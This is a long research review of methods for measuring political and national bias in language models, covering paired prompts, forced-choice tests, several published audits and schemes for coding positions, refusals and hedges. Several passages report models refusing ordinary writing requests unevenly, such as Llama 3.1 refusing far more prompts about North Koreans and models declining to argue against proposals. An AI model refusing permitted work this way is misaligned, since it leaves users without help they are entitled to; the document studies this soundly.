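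These results help explain why the original robustness checks looked so good. Mazeika's team had translated the prompts into other languages, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in long software logs, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. But a correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as a cure for a disease against a coffee mug, so it can stay near 1 even when the much smaller differences between nationalities change. Software logs also have no bearing on how a model values lives, whereas a news article might.

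Trhlik and colleagues tested this contrast by asking models which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture or the cooler people. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the question changed the results significantly in 10% of the comparisons and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%, but changing the task did so in 37%. All five models also favoured rich countries more when the question came with no task than they did on average. The bare question that most studies use therefore has its own slant, and would make Claude and the other models look friendlier to rich countries than they do when writing a video script.

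Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the human-life outcomes in nearly the same order in every task, with a correlation of at least 0.96, while Qwen's lowest correlation was 0.42. Part of Claude's consistency may come from an obvious preference for preventing a death over adding one year of life. Still, a stable order among the regions would be better evidence of a disposition than any single exchange rate.

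### Telling a disposition from an artefact

A disposition here means a tendency that shows up across different ways of asking and affects what the model does when nobody is asking about its values. The Mazeika team took a step towards testing this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities are more than noise, but the model is still answering a hypothetical question about its preferences.

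A large change in a model's questionnaire score can coincide with a small change in its other work. Debevc and colleagues found that political role instructions moved one Gemma model's economic score from −7.42 to +6.94, across most of the scale. But political roles and their wording changed how likely models were to label a text as hate speech by no more than 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Five checks can help separate the two explanations:

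| Check | What the evaluator changes | Result that suggests a disposition | Result that suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | Swaps the two outcomes | The same country wins in both positions | The same letter wins in both positions |
| Neutral option | Adds "no preference" | The model still takes a side in many pairs | It almost always picks the neutral answer |
| Rewording | Spells out what happens to both groups; uses other names for the same people | The direction holds and the ratio changes little | The gap closes, or depends on the name |
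| Reasoning | Lets the model write its reasons first | The gap remains and the reasons mention the group | The gap closes, or the reasons show another reading of the question |
| Open-ended behaviour | Sets a realistic task, such as allocating a charity's budget, and varies only the nationality | The same group does worse | Nationality makes no difference |

No single check is enough. A model can pass the neutral-option test because it was trained to give polite answers, and a real preference can shrink when a model has time to reason. The last check matters most because it measures the behavior people worry about, although open-ended writing is also sensitive to prompts.

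By these standards, GPT-4o's exchange rates between countries look like a weak tie-breaking preference that the test format magnified. GPT-4o did rank the countries consistently when answering one kind of question, but the ratio of 20 to one came mostly from the wording, the lack of a neutral option and the exponential in the formula. The 2025 results on race are harder to dismiss, since several companies' models ranked white people last by a wide margin, and the neutral-option test covered neither those models nor that topic. These results justify running the remaining checks, but don't yet show that any of these models would treat white people worse in practice.

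Forced-choice tests are most informative when the model's actual task also requires a choice. A hospital that uses a model to rank patients for a single bed cannot use an answer of "no preference", and even a 55% tendency to favour one nationality would affect who gets treated. The evaluator should test the ranking task itself, using realistic patient records that differ only in nationality, and report how often the ranking changes.

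## Paired requests and open-ended writing tasks

People ask models for essays, speeches and short explanations much more often than they ask them to choose between two lives. Since 2025, developers and academics have built tests around such writing requests. In some tests, they ask for both sides of an argument and compare the results. In others, they don't specify a side and record which one the model takes.

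### Building a matched pair

To build a matched pair, the evaluator picks a disputed question, writes a request to argue one side, and writes a second request that changes only the side. For example, "Write a 500-word essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise" is paired with the same sentence ending in "should not rise". The evaluator sends each request in a new conversation so that the first reply can't influence the second.

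Using the same topic for both requests in a pair controls for habits tied to that topic. A model may write dull essays about wages and vivid ones about abortion, or attach warnings to anything about abortion, but neither habit creates a difference within a pair. An evaluator who compared an essay for higher wages with an essay against abortion couldn't tell whether a difference came from these habits or from the essays' politics.

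A pair doesn't control for differences between the sides themselves, such as one having better evidence or far more published writing behind it. This matters in a test of hostility because a critical essay about any country's past may be easier to write well than a proud one. Adding a second pair about another country deals with this problem. The evaluator asks for an essay arguing that Americans should be proud of their country's history and one arguing that they should not, then makes the same two requests about the French.

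Let *q* be the quality of an essay on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap for each country is

*G* = *q*(essay for pride) − *q*(essay against pride),

and the figure that bears on hostility is the difference between the two gaps:

*D* = *G*(United States) − *G*(France).

Suppose the American essays score 6 for pride and 8 against it, and the French essays score 7 and 8. Then *G* is −2 for the United States and −1 for France, so *D* is −1. The American pair alone shows a two-point gap, but one point of it also appears in the French pair and so isn't specific to America.

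The two sides also need to be equally strong. "Should be ashamed" is a harsher claim than "should not be proud", so pairing pride with shame makes one of the requested essays more extreme. A model that tends to avoid extreme language would then produce a gap even if it had no bias for or against the country.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

The best-known test of this type comes from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It covers 150 topics in American politics, each with two opposing positions. The test uses nine task types, such as arguing a case, writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story, and has one pair of requests per topic for each type, or 1,350 pairs in all.

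Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the LLM judge, scoring the replies on three separate measures. For even-handedness, it compared both replies and chose between three options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes released with the test, explains that the score uses the probability the judge assigns to the third option. A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5. The criteria for helpfulness depend on the task, such as evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, or originality and execution for stories.

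The other two measures score each reply separately from 1 to 5. One rates how far the reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, from a direct argument with no caveats to a reply so hedged that its position is hard to find. The other rates refusal, and a reply can contain any number of caveats and still count as full compliance. Anthropic averages each of these measures over the two replies in a pair.

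| Model | Even-handed pairs | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | lower than the four models with figures | not stated in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | lower than the four models with figures | not stated in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

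The models were tested under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so the test partly measures whether that training worked.

To check the judge, Anthropic had other models grade the replies to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs are even-handed, so judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who each labelled 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only moderate for the two models, at 0.55.

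The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the disagreement between the two judges, GPT-5 and Claude, to two kinds of reply pair. The disagreement was largest on Llama 4. In one kind of pair, one reply was pleasant but empty, saying that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In the other, both replies helped but one was clearly better argued. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of both kinds, while Claude failed them. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge interprets "similarly helpful".

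### Even-handed by declining

A model can also score well by refusing to help either side, because the judge assesses whether the two requests are treated equally. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) adapted Anthropic's grading prompt for other languages, and their version explicitly allows a model to decline both requests.

The even-handedness score therefore needs the refusal rate beside it. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of requests and otherwise help both sides equally. One always refuses both halves of a pair, so all its pairs are even-handed. The other only ever refuses one half, so 20% of its pairs are uneven, but neither figure shows which side it refused. This matters most in a test of hostility, because refusing to write about pride in any country's history is different from refusing only the essay in favour of pride in American history.

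Later Claude models have stayed near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026. In the system card published with Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it describes their results on bias as close to those of earlier models. With scores this high, most of the remaining information is in the few uneven pairs. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 of them, and an evaluator interested in hostility would want to know which side each one favoured.

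### Questions that already carry a slant

Users often reveal their politics in how they word a question. OpenAI's October 2025 test reflects this by wording a question five ways on each of 100 topics, for about 500 prompts. The versions range from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". In the questions about the border, the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

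In these prompts, the liberal user asks why the country pays for border enforcement, while the conservative asks why it doesn't send the military. Good answers to those questions would differ, so the prompts are not matched pairs, and OpenAI doesn't compare the answers with each other. Instead, GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before replying, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on the five kinds of bias listed earlier, where lower is better. For example, putting the user's words in scare quotes counts as invalidating the user, and amplifying the user's stance counts as escalation. A refusal counts only if there is no valid reason for it under OpenAI's Model Spec. The rubric is strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero.

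Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. It was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all responses, including recipes and code, so it doesn't show how often a political question gets a biased answer.

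Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could reflect a left lean, since a model may go along more readily with a liberal user, or the liberal prompts may have been more inflammatory. Without matched wording, these explanations can't be distinguished. An evaluator of hostility faces the same ambiguity when a user opens with contempt for America and the model responds with contempt too. Equally heated prompts from a patriot and a critic, repeated for a second country, would show whether the model echoes both users or mainly the critic.

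### Thirty words to answer

The Washington Post judged OpenAI's models much less favorably. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to several models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning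 answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. The objection has some merit, since a short limit makes it harder to include a second view, and Schaul tested the models through the developer interface with the Post's own system prompt. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, and the limit doesn't explain why one-sided answers would lean left.

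The Post took its questions and most of its prompt from the Stanford and Dartmouth study of perceived slant described earlier, which had allowed longer answers. Raters in that study compared anonymous answers from two models side by side, producing 180,126 evaluations. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that the models leaned left. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Post found the same order a year later with newer models and a different scoring method.

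The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers also added a short instruction to be neutral, which significantly reduced the perceived left lean, particularly among Republicans. Much of the slant in such answers is therefore a default that one sentence can shift, which doesn't fit well with the idea of deep-seated hostility. But the ratings can't rule out that the instruction hides a lean that returns in other tasks.

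### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested a wider range of tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters to the editor and Instagram captions. The tasks came from IssueBench, an earlier collection of prompts based on real users' requests. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses in total, all to Swedish prompts.

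Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, and refusal. Balanced answers therefore counted as neutral, not as refusals, and refusals made up 0.9% of the usable texts. The researchers had not finished checking Gemini's labels against those of human coders.

On the neutral prompts, GPT was the most balanced of the six models, writing mostly neutral or mixed texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Gemini did so on 43, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 proposals. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

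That last result suggests a weakness in the neutral prompts. One example the researchers give is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already asks for support. Two of their results show the effect on the scores, which run from −2 for opposition to +2 for support. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.827 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.789 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A progressive would favour the first and a conservative the second, so the models were largely supporting whatever proposal they got. Grok scored −0.459 and +1.922, taking the conservative side both times. If the two proposals are treated as rough opposites, reversing the sign of the repeal score and averaging it with the other cancels the tendency to agree. The five models then score about +0.02 in the progressive direction, almost exactly in the middle, and Grok scores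 about −1.19.

Grok also differed from the other models on migration and crime. It scored +1.216 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.034. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

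The researchers then measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties within a model was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure also favours parties with mild positions, because Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote only neutral text would therefore come out closest to whichever party answered least emphatically. A party label describes a model's position only relative to the parties in the comparison, so these results differ in meaning from those of an earlier American study with a similar method, in which all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

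### Word choice and sentiment

A text can lean politically without stating a position, for instance by calling the same tax an "estate tax" or a "death tax". Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, looked for such wording in 20 conversational models. Rozado selected the 1,000 two-word terms most typical of each party in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. He then had the models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and commentary on 290 public figures and compared how often they used each term.

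The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of frequencies differ and is 0 when they are identical. If *M*, *D* and *R* are the frequencies of the terms in the model's text, in Democratic speeches and in Republican speeches, the score is

*S* = JSD(*M*, *D*) − JSD(*M*, *R*).

A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models had negative scores. Rozado validated the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where the scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. He also notes that Democratic terms such as "health insurance" may just be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", which would make the score of any ordinary text more negative.

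The part of the study closest to measuring hostility used GPT-4o mini to label the commentary on each public figure as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The prompts were neutral, such as a request for the most important facts about the person. The models wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than right-of-centre ones. Part of this difference could reflect the figures' records. The list included leaders of several Western countries, but Rozado grouped them by politics, not nationality. An evaluator could regroup the published responses to compare American leaders with foreign leaders on the same political side.

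Rozado combined these measures with ratings of the policy recommendations and three political questionnaires to rank 20 models from least to most biased. GPT-4o came 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. Google's models have since topped several tests of neutrality. They may have changed a good deal between Gemini 1.5 and the 2026 versions, but the difference could equally be due to the test methods, since no study ran the same test on both.

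### One topic in sixteen languages

Amayuelas and colleagues sent paired and neutral requests to 11 models in 16 languages, on 14 topics from public transport to national identity. For each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, they asked for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, making about 74,000 passages across 2,464 cells. They varied the genre, the aspect of the topic and words such as "supporting" or "defending", so no two prompts in a cell were the same.

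They then worked out where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each cell, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell that cell's 10 supporting passages from its 10 opposing ones. They applied the probe to the neutral passages, giving each one a score of

*s* = 2*p* − 1,

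where *p* is the probability that the passage belongs with the supporting side. A passage with *p* = 0.65 scores +0.30, and one exactly between the sides scores 0. The researchers repeated this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them to get the cell's neutral point.

Each model supplies both ends of its own scale, so nobody has to decide where the political centre lies. But the scale doesn't measure how extreme those ends are. A model that wrote a weak case for immigration and a savage one against it could still have a neutral point of zero. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with human ratings of single passages (0.31 to 0.37), though the correlations were higher for averages over whole topics (0.51 to 0.77).

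Differences within cells made up 88% of the variance in the scores. The researchers attribute this variance to the wording of the prompts, since removing the randomness from the models' output barely changed it. Some of it is probably also measurement error, because each probe learned from little text. Of the remaining 12%, factors involving language accounted for 62% and the topic alone for 26%. Factors involving only the model, or the model and topic, accounted for a small part, and all model-related terms together for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

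The researchers also sampled five pairs of supporting and opposing passages per cell and used Gemini 3 Flash to grade them for even-handedness. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The supporting side got better help in 13.4% of pairs and the opposing side in 1.2%. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where between 60% and 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other topics.

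The models also hedged more when arguing against something than when arguing for it, by 0.43 points on the five-point scale, and this held in all 16 languages. Among the refusals the researchers checked by hand, refusals to argue against something outnumbered refusals to argue for it by 2.86 to 1. Three models produced most of the refusals, but refusals alone can't explain the pattern, because the four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics.

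A left lean is a reasonable reading of these results on gender, immigration and climate change, but the overall gap mixes political directions, because the "supporting" side also includes support for security measures, defence operations and national identity. The gap may partly reflect a reluctance to attack anything that sounds worthwhile, such as school systems or medical services. The Swedish results fit this explanation. Many of the policies tested there were harsh, including life sentences for teenagers, and models complied 97% to 99% of the time when asked to call a specific policy a bad idea, compared with 83% to 93% when asked to call it a good one.

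The measured even-handedness again depends on the judge. On a subset of pairs that three models graded, Gemini rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and sided with Gemini in 11. GPT-5.4 mini had passed long replies that didn't make the requested case, including some that listed the arguments only to rebut them. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in Anthropic's appendix, so evaluators should have people check such replies.

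### How many requests are enough

The 88% figure suggests that a handful of screenshots is too little evidence to judge a model. In Amayuelas and colleagues' data, all the terms that involve the choice of model add up to about 1.4% of the total variance. Averaging over ten wordings cuts the 88% to 8.8%, which is still about six times the 1.4%. It would take about 60 wordings to reduce the noise in one cell to the size of the differences between models.

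Averages over many cells are much more reliable than single cells. The researchers estimated how well their results would repeat with fresh prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.93 for the average of all 11 models on each topic in each language, but only about 0.40 for one model on one topic in one language. Ten wordings per cell are therefore enough to support a claim about AI models in general, but not a claim about the view of immigration Claude expresses in Greek.

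Repeating the same questions adds little information. The Post asked each question five times and got stable results, which rules out random variation in the replies but not an effect of the wording. If the roughly 30 questions are treated as a sample of a wider set of political issues, Claude's 43% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Anthropic's test is far larger, but its nine tasks on each topic are not fully independent. A score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points if all 1,350 pairs were independent. The margin would be about 3.5 points if the nine pairs on each topic always passed or failed together, since the test would then have only 150 independent results. The actual margin is somewhere between these, so the ranking of the top four models, which scored between 94% and 97%, means little.

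For the essays on national pride, the evaluator should write several dozen versions of the request and use every version for both countries. Any effect a phrase has on both countries' essays then cancels out in *D*. The evaluator should also publish how much *D* varies across versions, because a gap that appears in only a few of them probably comes from the phrasing.

### Why the verdicts differ

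| Test | What the model had to do | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Argue each side on request | GPT-5: 89% of pairs even-handed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Argue each side in 16 languages | GPT-5.4 mini: 84% of pairs even-handed | Gemini 3 Flash: 99.6% |
| Schaul | Answer a question in 30 words | GPT-5.5: 80% of answers left-leaning only | Gemini: both sides in over 90% |
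| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write about a proposal in Swedish | GPT: mostly neutral on 77 of 107 issues | Gemini 2.5 Pro: mostly neutral on 43 |
| Rozado | Recommend policies, describe public figures, take questionnaires | GPT-4o: 17th of 20 for neutrality | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash: 19th and 20th |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different tasks as one. Anthropic's test specifies which side the model should argue, so it measures whether the model can and will make either case. The Post left the side open and measured which one the model supplied by default. A model can argue both sides well when asked and still favor one when the choice is left open, so Claude's recent scores of about 95% on paired requests are compatible with its 43% of left-only answers in the Post's test.

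The opposite results for OpenAI's models are harder to reconcile, because neither the Post nor the Swedish study told the model which side to take on its neutral questions. The Swedish texts could be much longer than 30 words, so they could present a second side more easily. The issues, the language and the exact model also differed. Running the Post's questions with several word limits would cost little and would show how much of the 80% is due to the word limit.

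### Which tests bear on hostility

The Post's audit, the study of perceived slant and the distances to Swedish parties mostly measure partisan lean, which is not in itself hostility to a country. The Post did ask one question about the country itself, whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Declining to defend conquest would count as hostility to America only if the same models defended it for another country.

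Anthropic's design is the easiest to adapt, since hostility to a country can take the form of weaker help for its defenders. The evaluator would replace the political positions with defences and criticisms of a country, add the second country, and report which side each uneven pair favoured. Hedging also needs to be reported by side. Anthropic's published figure averages the caveats over both replies, so it doesn't show whether they fell on the patriotic essay or the critical one. Amayuelas and colleagues subtract one side's figure from the other's, which preserves that difference.

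Critics could also fairly cite one result from their study. On national identity, the models' neutral passages were closer to the case against it in English than in any other language, at 0.46 below the topic average. Greek was next at 0.38 below, while Hindi was 0.34 above. The prompts named no country, and people in many countries write in English, so this result doesn't measure hostility to the United States. It is still a reason to run the essays on national pride in several languages, asking about America in Hindi and about India in English, to see whether the models' coolness depends on the language or the country.

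## Sorting responses into positions, refusals and hedges

An evaluator who runs the questions and essays on national pride gets thousands of replies, and must classify each one as a position, a refusal or a hedge before comparing the United States with France. Researchers use different rules for this, and the choice of rule can change which country a model seems to treat worse.

### Seven codes

The scheme below combines distinctions from several studies. Each reply gets one code for what it does, plus a stance code if it takes a side. The sample replies are invented answers to the question "Should Americans be proud of their country's history?"

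| Code | Invented reply | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a position | "I think they should be." | Favourable |
| States one side as fact | "It is a history of conquest and slavery, and nothing to be proud of." | Critical |
| Balanced answer | "Some people point to the Constitution, others to slavery." | None |
| Disclaims, then answers | "As an AI I have no nationality, but yes, there is much to be proud of." | Favourable |
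| Partly refuses | "I won't judge the whole history, but the Marshall Plan deserves pride." | Favourable, on the part answered |
| Rejects the premise | "Nobody can be proud of things they didn't do." | None |
| Fully refuses | "I'd rather not discuss national pride." | None |

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) distinguishes opinions that a system presents as its own from claims that it states as fact. Stating the answer as fact is right for a settled question, such as whether people are causing climate change, but national pride is not a settled question. A model that presents its criticism of France as opinion and its criticism of America as fact treats the two countries differently, even if their stance scores match.

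The codes for mixed replies come from two other teams. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, recommend a separate category for replies that disclaim and then answer. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, use "partial refusal" for replies that reflect competing aims, such as "I do not endorse but I suppose you could do the following". They also code irrelevant or nonsensical output as a failure, a category any real dataset will need.

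A reply's stated intention doesn't always match its content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 16 models refuse harmful requests, therefore judges compliance only by whether the reply delivers what the user asked for, so "I can't write that" followed by a complete essay counts as compliance. The study separately records the reason given for a refusal: none, a lack of ability, the developer's rules, or the wrongness of the request. An evaluator of hostility should also record the reason, because "It would be wrong to celebrate that history" expresses a judgement of the country and "My guidelines don't allow political essays" does not.

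For replies that take a side, it is useful to add a column for whether the stance concerns the target or the action. Annotators record this for disputed cases in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts. The distinction separates "the invasion was a crime", which judges an action, from "America is a criminal country", which judges the country itself.

### Where the balanced answers go

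Timoneda counts a description of both sides as a refusal, but counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a position, because the system endorses that view. The judge prompt in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) instead classifies balanced answers as neutral, as Bruinsma and colleagues did. In both of these latter schemes, the neutral category also includes neutral descriptions, and in the Swedish study it includes unclear replies too.

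To see what difference this makes, suppose the evaluator collects 100 replies about each country. The numbers are invented.

| Code | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a position | 34 (10 favourable, 24 critical) | 15 (3 favourable, 12 critical) |
| States one side as fact | 14 (2 favourable, 12 critical) | 5 (all critical) |
| Disclaims, then answers | 16 (6 favourable, 10 critical) | 6 (2 favourable, 4 critical) |
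| Partly refuses | 6 (2 favourable, 4 critical) | 4 (1 favourable, 3 critical) |
| Balanced answer | 20 | 60 |
| Rejects the premise | 3 | 4 |
| Fully refuses | 7 | 6 |

An evaluator can score each favourable reply +1 and each critical reply −1. The evaluator leaves balanced answers out of the average if they count as refusals, or scores them 0 if they count as neutral.

| Balanced answers count as | Replies without a score | Mean stance, United States | Mean stance, France | Harsher on |
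|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30% and 70% | −0.43 | −0.60 | France |
| Neutral | 10% and 10% | −0.33 | −0.20 | United States |

Both rows are correct. When this model takes a side, it criticizes France more consistently than America. But users get a critical reply 50% of the time when they ask about America and only 24% of the time when they ask about France. If evaluators publish the count for every code, readers can see both facts.

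Treating real refusals as neutral hides even larger differences. In Timoneda's experiment, DeepSeek's model refused to answer 76% of users' questions about abortion. The average score of its remaining answers ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 on a ten-point scale of support for legal abortion, depending on the politics the user had revealed. Scoring every refusal at the midpoint makes the model look fairly moderate.

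### What a refusal filter removes

Many evaluators delete refusals before scoring. Kashif and colleagues tested how deleting them affects a bias audit. They gave three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a current or past mental health condition. In one dataset, the model rated how it would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and explained the rating. In the other, it recommended an action, such as how to handle a request for housing assistance. Each dataset had 360 responses.

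The filter removed any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. The researchers checked the matches by hand and found 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the first dataset, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76. The ratio is lower in the second dataset because Llama refused more of the American prompts too, but the gap between the two refusal rates is slightly wider, at 42 percentage points against 38.

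The researchers then applied seven instruments: two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a toxicity classifier called toxic-bert, and four LLM judges. They first scored only the answers, then put the refusals back. On the first dataset, three of the instruments found more bias against North Koreans in the answers, and all three found less of it once the refusals were included:

| Instrument | North Korean to American ratio, answers only | With refusals included |
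|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

The Mistral judge's first ratio is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.35 to 16.17. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so they barely distinguished the groups.

Simple arithmetic explains the fall. Let *f* be the share of a group's answers that an instrument flags and *r* the share of its prompts that the models refuse. If the instrument treats every refusal as clean, the share it flags among all replies is (1 − *r*)*f*. The ratio between the groups is therefore multiplied by

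(1 − *r*(North Korean)) / (1 − *r*(American)).

In the first dataset, the three models together refused 24% of North Korean prompts and 11% of American ones, so the multiplier is 0.86. The group whose prompts Llama refused more often appears less mistreated.

A better judge would not solve this. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals and cited the refusal itself as the harm in 10 of them. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts, because it was given one response at a time and could not detect which group got more refusals.

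### An apostrophe and the word "can"

Llama wrote 20 of its refusals to North Korean prompts with a curved apostrophe in "can't", but the original filter searched for a straight one and counted those refusals as answers. Before the researchers fixed this, the ratio in the second dataset was 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The other error made HurtLex, a list of hateful words, seem to detect the unequal refusals. The software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex contains "can", so each "can't" in a refusal counted as a hateful word. HurtLex was the only word list whose ratio rose when the refusals were added back, from 0.79 to 1.18 on the first dataset and from 0.92 to 1.50 on the second. Without the entry for "can", the ratios were 0.77 and 0.97.

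The study shows that an audit can miss a large difference in refusals, but it doesn't show that such differences are common. Only one model refused, and all three were small and compressed, so the refusal rates don't apply to systems such as Claude or ChatGPT. North Korean prompts may also have triggered caution about sanctions, which is unrelated to how a model treats nationalities in general. Llama's developer, Meta, is American, so the model served its developer's own society better.

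Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the content of completed answers. The refusal rate should come from the first attempt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted some refused prompts up to five more times but reported first-attempt refusal rates. This matters because a model that refuses 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, would refuse all six attempts only about 5% of the time.

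### Why hedges are harder to find

In Kashif and colleagues' first dataset, refusals were more common for North Koreans, but disclaimers about being an AI were more common for Americans. These disclaimers opened 28 of the 160 answers about Americans and 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. An evaluator who counted them as refusals would have found 48 refusals for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, almost eliminating the difference in refusals between the groups.

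Opening disclaimers are easy to identify because, like most refusals, they use stock phrases. Other hedges are harder because they are scattered through a reply that does the task, and the same words aren't always a hedge. For example, "I think" can soften a claim or introduce a firm opinion. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the linguist George Lakoff observed in 1973 that hedges can make a statement more or less fuzzy.

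Debevc and colleagues had trouble identifying hedges in models' explanations of their Political Compass answers. A strict list of refusal phrases matched only 0.04% of the explanations they checked from models answering social questions in an authoritarian-left role. A list of qualifying words matched 28.6% of explanations, but it ignored context, so it couldn't distinguish real hedging from moral distancing or ordinary careful language. For example, "Most historians agree that the policy may have killed thousands" contains two typical qualifiers but is a serious accusation. LLM judges didn't resolve the problem either, because they agreed on the explanations' broad stance but not on how direct the explanations were.

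Longer word lists bring their own errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two published lists into 536 hedging terms and had three reviewers check them. The reviewers judged 104 terms neutral, including "conclusion", and found that 46 others, such as "definitely", expressed more certainty, so about 28% of the list didn't signal uncertainty.

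Validation can also miss the problem. Li and colleagues' judge had a perfect score for detecting hedges in 77 refusals, but only because neither the judge nor the human raters found any, so a judge that could not recognise hedges would have scored the same.

A narrower definition of hedging helps. The judge prompt in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts language as hedging if it limits the certainty of the speaker's own claim, and excludes empty filler and giving in completely to the other person. Under that definition, "This is a complex topic" is a hedge only if the reply goes on to limit what it claims.

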